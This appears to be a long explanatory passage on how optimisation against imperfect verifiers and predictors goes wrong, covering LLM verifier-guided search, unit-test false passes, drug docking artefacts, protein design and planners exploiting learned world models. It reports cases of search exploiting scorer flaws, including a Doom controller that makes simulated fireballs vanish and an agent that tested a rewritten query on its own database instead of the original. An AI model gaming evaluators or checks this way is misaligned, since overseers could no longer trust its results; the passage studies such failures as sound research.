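Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5. A model starts two solutions, and a verifier gives them these invented scores:

| First step | Score after the first step | Score when finished | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the 50 multiples of 2 to the 20 multiples of 5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70 (wrong) |
| Count the numbers divisible by neither | 0.5 | 0.9 | 60 (correct) |

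Best-of-2 would return the correct answer because the verifier detects the double counting once both solutions are complete. A search that keeps only one partial solution discards the correct one after the first step, so the verifier's reliability on finished answers doesn't help.

Pruning can still be very worthwhile. Suppose a solution has ten steps, the model gets each one right 80% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the result. A single attempt succeeds 11% of the time, and at least one of two complete attempts succeeds 20% of the time. For roughly the same amount of writing, a system could draw two candidates for each step and keep the one with the higher score. Its success rate depends on how often the verifier chooses correctly between a right step and a wrong one:

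| Verifier chooses the right step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| Always | 66% |
| 9 times in 10 | 47% |
| 3 times in 4 | 28% |
| Half the time | 11% |

A larger budget allows more candidate steps, which makes it more likely that at least one is right but also brings more wrong steps that look convincing. If these effects cancel out, the verifier still chooses correctly 9 times in 10 at each step, and guided search still succeeds 47% of the time. The chance that at least one complete attempt is right rises from 49% with six attempts to 97% with 32.

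### Where repeated sampling overtakes guided search

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found this crossover in practice. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. They built both kinds of verifier from the same models, training the outcome verifiers on 50 or 100 sampled solutions per problem and the step verifiers on Math-Shepherd, a public dataset of solutions with step labels.

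The guided search was a beam search over whole steps of reasoning. In each round, the model wrote eight candidate steps for every solution the search would keep, and the verifier chose which to continue. To keep four solutions, for example, the verifier chose the best four of 32 candidates each round. Repeated sampling wrote the same number of complete solutions independently.

The researchers compared the methods by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. Guided search was well ahead when each method produced one solution. On GSM8K, search with step verifiers started with a lead of over 20 percentage points, but repeated sampling had overtaken it by the time each method produced 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with outcome verifiers at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

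Guided search's lead over repeated sampling fell more on harder problems. The table gives this lead in percentage points for DeepSeekMath. The last two rows come from separate experiments whose training data contained no problems of the level tested.

| MATH difficulty level | Outcome verifier, 1 solution | Outcome verifier, 32 solutions | Step verifier, 1 solution | Step verifier, 32 solutions |
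|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

This is awkward for guided search, because its main purpose is to help with problems where correct solutions are rare.

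Comparing the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions favours guided search, because it generated eight candidates for each step it kept, and so roughly eight times as much text. With equal compute, repeated sampling would probably have overtaken it sooner.

Coverage, however, favours repeated sampling. This result applies most directly to tasks such as theorem proving, where an exact checker can pick out a correct solution. Without such a checker, a user who needs one answer still has to pick it from the 32, and a poor choice can lose much of the advantage. The figures don't show which method is better in that case.

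### Selection fails more often than generation

Guided search can fail to solve a problem because the model never wrote a usable step or because the verifier discarded every usable one. To tell these apart, Yu, Li and Wang examined searches in which outcome verifiers kept 8 of 64 candidates each round. They had the model complete each partial solution 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and counted the partial solution as valid if any completion reached the right answer.

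Selection accounted for 77% to 89% of the unsolved problems, depending on the model and dataset. A partial solution counts as "valid" even if it succeeds only once in 16 tries, so some of the discarded candidates were poor prospects that a good verifier might well have dropped.

A second test supports the same diagnosis. As the researchers increased the number of candidate first steps to as many as 256, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the share of problems where the verifier kept a valid one barely rose, levelled off or even fell. Letting the verifier keep more candidates narrowed this gap but did not close it.

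To rely less on the verifier, the researchers drew eight candidates at random, with somewhat better odds for higher scores, instead of keeping the eight with the highest scores. In the most random version, if scores run from 0 to 1, the highest-scoring candidate is only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as the lowest-scoring one. This version kept a valid candidate more often than keeping the top eight did, by 1.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the two sets with unfamiliar levels.

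This result doesn't mean the verifier is worse than useless. The test measured whether at least one of eight survivors was valid, which favors a varied selection. A verifier that overrates one mistaken approach probably overrates similar candidates too, and they can fill all eight places. A lottery produces a more varied selection, but it would be a poor way to choose a single candidate. The researchers also measured the gain in individual rounds of selection, not in problems solved.

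Larger verifiers or more training data might push the crossover to larger budgets, but neither was tested. The step verifiers may have done especially badly because the Math-Shepherd labels are noisy and some are missing.

Other results are more favourable to guided search. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model guided by a step verifier was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis, which allows for imperfect verifiers, that beam search has a fundamental advantage over best-of-n. These findings don't necessarily conflict with the crossover, because a search can be much more accurate than a single answer and still fall behind repeated sampling as search power grows.

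Snell and colleagues suggest choosing the method to suit the problem. They sorted questions into five difficulty levels and, for each level, used the method that had worked best on other questions of that difficulty. This approach matched or nearly matched best-of-n with about a quarter of the computation, although they didn't count the computation needed to estimate difficulty. On the hardest questions, extra computation helped very little whichever method they used.

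### False passes put a ceiling on accuracy

Some verifiers only accept or reject a solution. Unit tests, for example, run a program on a few inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A system can keep generating programs until one passes, but that program may still be wrong if the tests don't cover the inputs it fails on.

Let $p$ be the chance that a drawn solution is correct, $c$ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct solution, and $f$ the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. A draw is accepted and correct with probability $cp$, and accepted but wrong with probability $f(1-p)$. Otherwise the system draws again, which happens with probability $r = 1 - cp - f(1-p)$. Adding up the chances of stopping with a correct solution on the first draw, the second and so on gives

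$$cp\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{cp}{1-r} = \frac{cp}{cp + f(1-p)}$$

This is the highest accuracy that resampling can reach on the problem, regardless of the number of draws. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and 4% of incorrect ones. If the model is right half the time, the ceiling is 96%. If it is right once in 100 attempts, the ceiling is 20%, because false passes outnumber correct solutions by about four to one.

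Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested what this means for weak models. They used two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, to which other researchers had added many more unit tests. They counted a program as a false pass if it passed the original tests but failed the expanded set. One false pass was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

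A higher share of the weaker models' passing programs were false passes. For several of these models, no amount of resampling could have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, because their accuracy ceiling was lower. Most of the effect came from tasks with especially poor tests, and the difference between weak and strong models was even clearer on those tasks alone.

Unlike overoptimisation, a ceiling doesn't make accuracy fall, since more draws still produce more correct answers. They also replace "no answer" with a wrong answer on some tasks, which matters if mistakes are costly. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 80% correct solutions and 1% false passes per draw, and half are hard, with 2% correct solutions and 8% false passes:

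| Maximum number of draws | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct solution returned | 41.0% | 49.5% | 51.8% | 55.9% | 59.4% |
| Tasks with a wrong solution returned | 4.5% | 8.2% | 11.5% | 26.7% | 40.6% |
| Correct minus wrong | 36.5 | 41.3 | 40.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 |

The system soon solves the easy tasks, so later draws go mostly to hard ones, where a program that passes is usually wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two draws.

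Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern on HumanEval. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. With a high enough penalty for mistakes, the best choice was not to use the model at all. False passes rose steeply for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but gradually for some other models, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

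People wrote these tests. Many real systems would have to rely on tests written by a language model, which can also reject correct programs. These rejections lower $c$ and, if $f$ stays the same, the ceiling.

### Exact checkers

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every line follows from the rules, so $f = 0$ and the ceiling is 100% for any problem where $cp > 0$. If the checker sometimes runs out of time on a correct proof, $c$ is lower and the system needs more draws, $1/(cp)$ on average.

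A learned verifier can safely guide the search for a proof if the system returns only proofs that pass an exact checker. Bad guidance can still prune every path that leads to a proof, but the system then returns nothing instead of a convincing but invalid proof.

What the checker certifies is the formal statement, which may not say what its author meant. For example, Erdős and Straus conjectured that for every whole number $n$ above 1, there are positive whole numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ with

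$$\frac{4}{n} = \frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{y} + \frac{1}{z}$$

The Erdős–Straus conjecture, which says that $4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z$ has a solution in positive integers for every integer $n \geq 2$, has resisted proof for decades. In Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, dividing one natural number by another discards the remainder, so 4/5 and 1/2 both equal 0. If the conjecture is written with this division, $x = y = z = 2$ works for every $n$ above 4, and the remaining cases take a minute by hand. Lean would be right to accept this proof, but it proves a trivial statement instead of the conjecture.

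The formal statement is a proxy for the intended one, and a strong search will find a flaw that makes the formal statement easy to prove. But a statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so a mathematician can check the statement closely and leave the proof to the machine.

### Spending more computation on verification

Most tasks have no exact checker, so some researchers use more of their compute to judge candidates rather than generate them. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) did this with language models that reason at length before answering. These models examined each step of a solution separately, without any special training as verifiers.

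They first tested whether the models could find the earliest mistake in 3,400 mathematical solutions. The scores are F1, which combines how many mistakes a verifier finds with how often its alarms are right:

| Verifier | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained step verifier, 72 billion parameters | 78.3 |
| QwQ-32B, reads the whole solution once | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B, reads it eight times and votes | 76.8 |
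| QwQ-32B, examines each step separately | 79.3 |
| QwQ-32B, examines each step eight times and votes | 82.0 |

Examining steps separately took about as much computation as reading the whole solution eight times, because the solutions averaged seven or eight steps. How the system used its computation therefore mattered as well as how much it used.

The researchers then used such verifiers to choose answers to mathematics, science and programming questions. With similar computation, a reasoning verifier choosing from 8 answers outperformed a conventional one choosing from 64 by 4.3 to 6.6%. On code, the conventional verifiers showed strong overoptimisation and the reasoning verifiers showed less. But the reasoning verifiers never chose from more than 8 answers, so the experiment doesn't show how they would perform in a much larger search.

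Examining each step also made the verifiers stricter. They accepted few wrong solutions but rejected more correct ones than verifiers that judged the solution as a whole. This often helps resampling, since a lower $f$ can raise the ceiling even if $c$ also falls. It is riskier for step-by-step search, which discards any correct path the verifier rejects. Averaging the step-level and whole-solution scores gave better results than using either alone.

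Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, extended the approach to agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. A language model asked to grade such work often gives two attempts the same mark, which happened in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The researchers instead averaged the 20 possible marks, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. An attempt the model rates as probably a 14 but possibly a 15 then scores higher than one it rates as certainly a 14.

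The verifier scored a successful attempt above a failed one in 73.1% of pairs when it used a single mark, and in 77.5% when it used 20 levels. Repeating the evaluation 16 times raised this share from 74.7% to 77.4%. Combining three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for one criterion. Even with the criteria combined, the verifier misjudged more than one pair in five.

Comparing every pair of candidates would take a lot of compute, so the method first compares each candidate with two others and then compares all of them with a few leaders. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

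The full method reached 86.5% on Terminal-Bench. Perfect selection would reach 98.9%, but that figure pools attempts from every system on the benchmark's leaderboard, so the verifier may not be responsible for the whole gap. In one failed attempt, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results, but it tested the new query on a database it had made itself instead of the original. The verifier described the problem so mildly that a coarse score could easily have hidden it.

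## Drug screening and protein design

Chemists looking for new drugs also rank candidate molecules with an imperfect predictor, but they can then make some of the top-ranked ones and test them in a laboratory. These tests show whether a larger search found better molecules or only ones that the predictor scores higher.

Most drugs work by binding to a protein. Docking programs predict which molecules will bind by fitting each one into a pocket on the protein in many positions and shapes. The programs estimate the binding energy of each fit and use the best value as the molecule's score. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, tried each molecule in about 2,761 orientations and an average of 174 shapes against one protein, which took about 0.7 seconds of computing time per molecule. Docking programs reach this speed by simplifying the physics,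 for example by holding the protein rigid.

The search budget in docking is mainly the size of the library, the list of molecules that the program scores. Until about 2016, chemists could choose from about 3.5 million molecules that suppliers had in stock. Suppliers then began to list molecules that nobody had made but that they could readily make to order, and by 2023 these libraries held over 29 billion. Laboratory testing has not grown at the same rate, and most teams still test dozens of molecules per screen.

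### How artefacts reach the top of the list

Lyu and colleagues docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins: the D4 dopamine receptor, the sigma-2 receptor and the 5-HT2A serotonin receptor. They then drew random subsets of the results, from 100,000 molecules to a billion, to simulate screening smaller libraries. The scores of the best 5,000 molecules kept improving as the library grew. Above a million molecules, each tenfold increase improved them by roughly the same amount.

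The score of the single best molecule improved faster than that. When the researchers inspected these winners, they found that the molecules didn't fit the protein especially well. Their scores came from errors in the program:

| Error | What it means physically | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Strained shape | The molecule has to bend into a shape that costs more energy than the score allows for | D4 |
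| Low desolvation penalty | The molecule has to shed the water around it before it can bind, and the score undercounts the cost | Sigma-2 |
| Wrong tautomer | The program puts a hydrogen atom in the wrong place, which changes how the molecule can bond with the protein | Sigma-2, 5-HT2A |
| Wrong partial charges | The program assigns the wrong electric charges to some atoms, so the attraction looks too strong | Sigma-2, 5-HT2A |

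In the screen of 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 were wrong tautomers. Beyond the top 100,000, artefacts almost disappeared.

Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artefacts from ordinary false positives, which score somewhat too well because the program is approximate. Ordinary false positives are common and occur throughout the ranked list, whereas artefacts are rare but concentrated at the top, where chemists pick the molecules to test. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artefact, a library of a billion contains 10,000 of them, so if chemists test 100 molecules, those could all be artefacts.

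Before a large screen, chemists usually check whether a docking program ranks known binders above other molecules. These checks use too few molecules to reveal a rare artefact. Fixing each artefact after it appears only partly solves the problem, because the next protein may expose a different one.

Lyu and colleagues proposed a remedy that requires no knowledge of the errors. A team could test 20 molecules from the top 100, 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000, and so on down to rank 1,000,000, instead of testing all of the top 100. In simulations of large libraries, this cut the share of artefacts among the tested molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%. It may sacrifice little, because a molecule some way down the list can be as likely to bind as one at the top. Earlier laboratory tests on the D4 and sigma-2 receptors had found that the hit rate, the share of tested molecules that bind, rises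 with the score and then levels off.

### The laboratory comparison on AmpC

The enzyme AmpC helps bacteria resist penicillin and related antibiotics, so a molecule that blocks it could make those drugs work again. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared two screens against it. *Virtual screening. Validated*, a commentary on the study, gives the hit rates:

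| | Smaller screen | Larger screen |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules docked | 99 million | 1.7 billion |
| Molecules tested | 44 | 1,521 |
| Hit rate | 11.4% | 22.4% |
| Hit rate with 44 molecules from each screen | 11.4% | 47.7% |

The 22.4% refers to the 1,296 molecules that behaved well in the test and ranked in the top 1% by score. The larger screen also found stronger and more varied inhibitors, and hit rates rose steadily with the docking score.

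The doubling is uncertain because the smaller screen had only five hits, which is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 4% to 25%. When the researchers drew smaller samples from the 1,521 molecules, the hit rate stabilized only when a sample contained several hundred. The selection methods also differed, since the larger screen included both molecules chosen by score alone and molecules chemists had picked by hand. The comparison of 44 with 44 shows a much bigger gap, but it uses especially promising molecules from the larger screen.

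A newer screen supports the same conclusion. Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, searched a library of 13.2 billion molecules. AmpC binds almost exclusively to negatively charged molecules, so they docked only the 360 million with that charge. Of the 241 high-ranking molecules they tested, 106 (44%) were active.

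They also compared 187 molecules from this screen with the 187 top-scoring tested molecules from the screen of 1.7 billion. The larger library yielded 27 inhibitors that worked at concentrations below 13 micromolar, compared with 11 from the smaller one. Its best inhibitor worked at 220 nanomolar, making it almost four times as potent as the smaller library's best. Many other hits were weak, because both screens counted a molecule as active at up to 400 micromolar, about 1,800 times the concentration at which the best inhibitor worked.

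The same research group ran all these screens on an enzyme it knows unusually well. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* studied another protein and also found stronger binders in a library of 2.6 billion molecules than in one of 7 million. However, its researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, which they acknowledge was too few.

### Why hits and artefacts can increase together

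These laboratory gains don't contradict the finding that artefacts multiply. According to Mailhot and colleagues, earlier screens had the best hit rates at around the top 1 in 100,000 molecules, while artefacts began to appear beyond the top one in a million. Applying those two fractions to the AmpC libraries gives a rough picture:

| Library size | Top 1 in 100,000 | Top 1 in a million, where artefacts appear | Promising molecules outside the artefact range |
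|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 990 | 99 | 891 |
| 1.7 billion | 17,000 | 1,700 | 15,300 |
| 13.2 billion | 132,000 | 13,200 | 118,800 |

The numbers of artefacts and good candidates both grow in proportion to the library. A team that always tests the top 100 molecules would therefore move deeper into the artefact range. If it avoids that range, it has far more good candidates to choose from, and can use all its tests on molecules that score higher than nearly all of the library.

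The AmpC researchers excluded top-ranked molecules without a negative charge, and chemists inspected many of the rest. In the highest-scoring group of 727 molecules from the screen of 1.7 billion, over 96% already had a negative charge, and most of the others were artefacts. The charge rule removed these artefacts without anyone having to identify the specific error. Chemists can use such a rule only when they already know a good deal about what the protein binds.

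Mailhot and colleagues also found a benefit from searching less thoroughly. Their ChemSTEP method docks a sample of the library, picks varied molecules with high scores, and docks others that resemble them. It found half of the top-scoring molecules after docking 0.03% of the library. Stopping early never lowered the hit rate, and it raised the share of strong inhibitors among the molecules found. The researchers suggest the method finds large families of similar molecules first, and that these families are more likely to contain strong binders. A high score shared by many similar molecules may also be more trustworthy than an isolated one, which would fit Manheim's advice to be wary of tall, narrow peaks.

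### Rescoring with a second function

Artefacts depend on the errors of a particular scoring function, so a function with different errors may expose them. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* tested this idea by rescoring docked molecules with FACTS, a method that estimates the effect of the surrounding water differently. When the researchers plotted the two scores against each other, most true hits fell into one cluster. They flagged the molecules outside it as likely artefacts. The drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments describes the results in detail in *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024).

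They first applied the method to AmpC molecules that the laboratory had already tested. Of the 268 that FACTS flagged, 262 (98%) were inactive, though more than three quarters of all the tested molecules were inactive anyway. For nine other sets of screening results, the method flagged between 7% and 19% of the high-scoring molecules. In six of these sets it flagged no strong binders, and in each of the other three it wrongly flagged one.

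*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports stronger evidence from a new experiment. The team selected 128 untested molecules with very high docking scores against AmpC, 39 of which FACTS had flagged. None of the 39 was active, while 51 (57%) of the 89 unflagged molecules were.

Without the filter, the hit rate for all 128 molecules would have been 40%. The gain from 40% to 57% depends on the mix of molecules the team chose to test. If only 10% of a list were artefacts, removing them would raise the hit rate from 51% to 57%. The filter helps most when a team picks from the very top of a large screen, where artefacts can be the majority.

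The researchers also tested two more computationally intensive methods on the same molecules. GBMV, another way of modelling water, caught at most 24 of the 39 and wrongly flagged nine true binders. Absolute binding free energy perturbation, a detailed physical simulation, caught 37 and flagged none of the confirmed hits. More computation alone therefore doesn't make a second score a better filter.

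Neural networks that predict the joint structure of a protein and a molecule could also provide second scores. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested two of them, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, on molecules from three earlier docking screens. The scores were AlphaFold 3's confidence in the molecule's position and Boltz-2's prediction of how strongly the molecule binds. The table shows how often each score would rank a random active molecule above a random inactive one, compared with 50% for guessing.

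| Protein | Molecules tested | Docking | Boltz-2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-2 receptor | 506 | 78.8% | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| AmpC | 1,293 | 76.5% | 68.1% | 60.5% |
| D4 dopamine receptor | 541 | about 71% | about 71% | 46.4% |

Boltz-2 did better than docking on one protein and worse on another, and AlphaFold 3 did worse on all three. Both are about 10,000 times slower than docking. The comparison probably favours docking, because docking had selected most of these molecules. However, the original teams had deliberately included some with mediocre scores.

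A network that ranks molecules no better than docking could still help catch artefacts. FACTS worked by revealing where two scores disagreed, whereas this test used each score separately. Kim and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the networks' scores and the docking scores, so combining them may help.

### Designing proteins against a structure predictor

AlphaFold and similar networks predict a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence and give each prediction a confidence score. Protein designers can search for a new sequence that such a network predicts, with high confidence, will fold into a stable shape or attach to a chosen target.

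This search has no fixed library. A chain of 100 amino acids, with 20 options at each position, has about $10^{130}$ possible sequences. The confidence score can also be badly wrong on unusual inputs. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers altered proteins to fill their binding pockets. The networks still placed molecules there with high confidence, although this was physically impossible.

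Early results were better than these problems might suggest. In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* (2021), Anishchenko and colleagues began with random sequences and repeatedly changed single amino acids, favouring changes that made the structure predicted by trRosetta, an older network, more sharply defined. They then had bacteria produce 129 of the resulting proteins, of which 27 formed uniform particles and showed signs of the intended structure. The team worked out the detailed structures of three, and all closely matched the predictions.

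Searching against AlphaFold, a more accurate predictor, produced many designs that were insoluble when made in bacteria, even though AlphaFold was confident about their structures. In *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (2022), Dauparas and colleagues kept the shapes that the search had found but replaced the sequences using ProteinMPNN, a network that learned from known proteins which sequences suit a given shape. The median yield of soluble protein rose from 9 to 247 milligrams per litre of bacterial culture. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 73 were soluble and 50 also assembled as intended.

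This suggests that many of the shapes were sound and that the search had mainly harmed the sequences. The search had changed each sequence to raise AlphaFold's confidence, and some of those changes made the real protein worse. ProteinMPNN did not optimize its sequences for that confidence, so it was unlikely to reproduce those changes.

A second predictor can also help by rejecting designs. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (2023), Bennett and colleagues started with proteins that a physics-based program had designed to attach to particular targets. They used AlphaFold or a similar network to check whether each protein would fold and attach as planned, and the success rate rose nearly tenfold. AlphaFold was an independent check because the original search had optimised a different score.

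BindCraft, which Pacesa and colleagues published in 2025, combines these approaches to design proteins that attach to a chosen target. It first adjusts the new protein's sequence to improve AlphaFold 2's prediction of the two proteins together. A version of ProteinMPNN then rewrites the parts of the new protein that don't touch the target. Finally, BindCraft checks the design with physics-based measures and a version of AlphaFold 2 trained only on single proteins. In laboratory tests, 10% to 100% of the designs attached, depending on the target.

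BindCraft doesn't change the part of the sequence that touches the target after the search, so optimising a sequence directly against a predictor can produce working proteins. However, the success rates count only designs that passed the final checks, so they don't show how often the search alone would have succeeded. The two versions of AlphaFold 2 are also closely related and may share some errors, so the physics-based checks and laboratory tests matter more.

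In both fields, searching harder helped when artefacts made up a small enough share of the candidates that reached the laboratory. Where artefacts were common, researchers needed other knowledge to remove them, such as AmpC's preference for negative charge or a score with different errors. A moderate success rate was then useful because researchers could identify the working candidates by testing them. Of the 241 molecules tested from the largest AmpC screen, 106 worked.

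## Planners that exploit errors in a learned world model

A robot reaching for a cup has to commit to a movement before it sees the result, so it may use a world model, which predicts what each movement would lead to. Some world models predict the next camera image, while others predict a compressed description of it or only the reward.

A planner searches for actions with good predicted outcomes. It runs each candidate plan through the model one step at a time (a rollout) and scores the result. The game programs described earlier had exact rules, so only the evaluator could be wrong. With a learned world model, the predicted positions can be wrong too.

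### How errors accumulate and why a planner selects them

To look several steps ahead, the planner feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next, so errors carry over. Suppose the model adds an error of 1 mm at every step, and each step also multiplies the existing error by 1.1, as can happen with a robot that is hard to balance. After $H$ steps the error in millimetres is

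$$1 + 1.1 + \dots + 1.1^{H-1} = \frac{1.1^H - 1}{0.1}$$

This gives 16 mm after 10 steps, 57 mm after 20 and about 1.2 metres after 50. Newer models still drift in this way. *WorldProbe* (2026) tested ten video world models and found that picture quality fell over long rollouts, although recent models generally degraded less than earlier ones.

Random errors in a model partly cancel out over a long plan, but a planner can select plans in which they add up. Suppose a plan has 25 steps with ten possible actions at each, and all actions are equally good in reality. The model misjudges how much closer each action brings the robot to its goal, with a random error of about 1 cm. For a plan picked at random, the total error is typically about 5 cm and is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. The best-looking of 1,000 random plans will end about 15 cm further from the goal than predicted.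 The best-looking of all possible plans uses the action with the most favourable error at every step. That error averages 1.54 cm, so the plan will end about 38 cm further from the goal than predicted.

The choice does no harm here because all the plans are equally good. In practice, plans differ in quality. World models are also less accurate away from their training data, so the plans a model overestimates most tend to be unusual ones, which may work badly.

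*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the real environment ranks them in reverse. It proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies. A single wrongly ranked pair meets the definition, so the theorem doesn't establish how often a planner would find one or how much it would lose. The paper also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead a planner can look while avoiding a relaxed form of exploitation.

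### The agent that made fireballs disappear

Ha and Schmidhuber gave an early and much simpler example in *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 games of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute).

One network compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm then used the second network in place of the game to search for a good controller, a simple formula with 1,088 adjustable numbers that chooses the player's moves.

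In early experiments, the search found a controller whose movements kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. These movements have no such effect in the real game. The controller also received the world model's internal state as an input, which made the flaw easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulated game less predictable. Their network gave a probability distribution over possible next frames, and raising its temperature made the frame it drew more random. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

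| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. The search doesn't fully explain this failure. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever the player did, so almost any controller would have scored well in the model.

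Adding randomness makes it harder for a controller to rely on one exact flaw in the model, but too much makes the simulated game too hard to learn from. Choosing the temperature, which controls the randomness, by scores in the model would have selected the worst setting, so finding the best one required tests in the real game.

### Shorter rollouts

Errors have less time to accumulate if the planner stops sooner. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, first worked out how little a long rollout can guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error of a one-step prediction, measured as the largest difference between the predicted and the real probability of any event. Let $r_{\max}$ be the largest reward per step, and $\gamma$ the discount, a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For a policy that behaves like the one that collected the training data, their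 bound becomes

$$\text{true return} \ge \text{predicted return} - \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a model error of 1%, the subtracted term is 198 $r_{\max}$, while the highest possible return is 100 $r_{\max}$, so the guarantee is useless. The bound is a worst case, and a similar bound for short rollouts is best at a rollout length of zero, which means not using the model. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how quickly the model's error grew as the policy moved away from its training data. The error grew more slowly when the model had more data, and taking this into account made short rollouts worthwhile.

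In their method, each rollout starts from a real state the robot has already visited and runs for only a few steps, and the policy learns from many of these rollouts. They tested different rollout lengths on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task lasts 1,000 steps. The best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, and a fixed length of one step kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

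With short rollouts, training a simulated four-legged robot took 300,000 real steps to reach a level that a leading method without a world model reached after 3 million. Janner and colleagues also checked whether the policy was exploiting the model's errors. Predicted and real returns on Hopper were highly correlated, and across all the tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return, whereas exploitation would have produced overestimates.

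A drawback of short rollouts is that they don't show what happens after they end. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) gave a planner the exact physics and true reward for the Hopper robot but let it look only 20 steps ahead. Searching harder lowered its return from 575 to 396, because in most runs the robot fell over before the episode ended. A system can use another learned predictor to estimate what follows the rollout, but the search may then exploit that predictor's errors.

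### Penalising disagreement

Another remedy is to train an ensemble, several models that learn from the same data but start from different random settings or see different samples of it. Their predictions tend to differ more on unfamiliar cases, so a planner can subtract a penalty for disagreement from each plan's score. Janner and colleagues more simply picked one member at random for each prediction, so that the policy couldn't depend on the mistakes of any single network.

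Bakshi and Bose tested the penalty on learned predictors of reward. Their planner used exact physics in the main experiments, so any error about a plan came from the reward predictor. At each step it drew 256 plans close to those of a policy copied from demonstrations, then averaged them with more weight on the higher scores. In a hard search, nearly all the weight goes to the very highest scores. The table gives the true return and, in brackets, the number of successful runs for a simulated robot arm:

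| | Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no search | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1111 (10 of 10) |
| Hard search, true reward | 1090 (10 of 10) | 1090 (10 of 10) | 1139 (10 of 10) |
| Hard search, one predictor | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| Hard search, five predictors with penalty | 801 (10 of 10) | 261 (1 of 10) | 406 (8 of 10) |

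The penalty repaired most of the damage in one setting but had almost no effect in the other two. The predictors had learned many of the same mistakes from the same labels, so their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. As with language models, the penalty also requires extra computation and creates a bias against good but unusual candidates.

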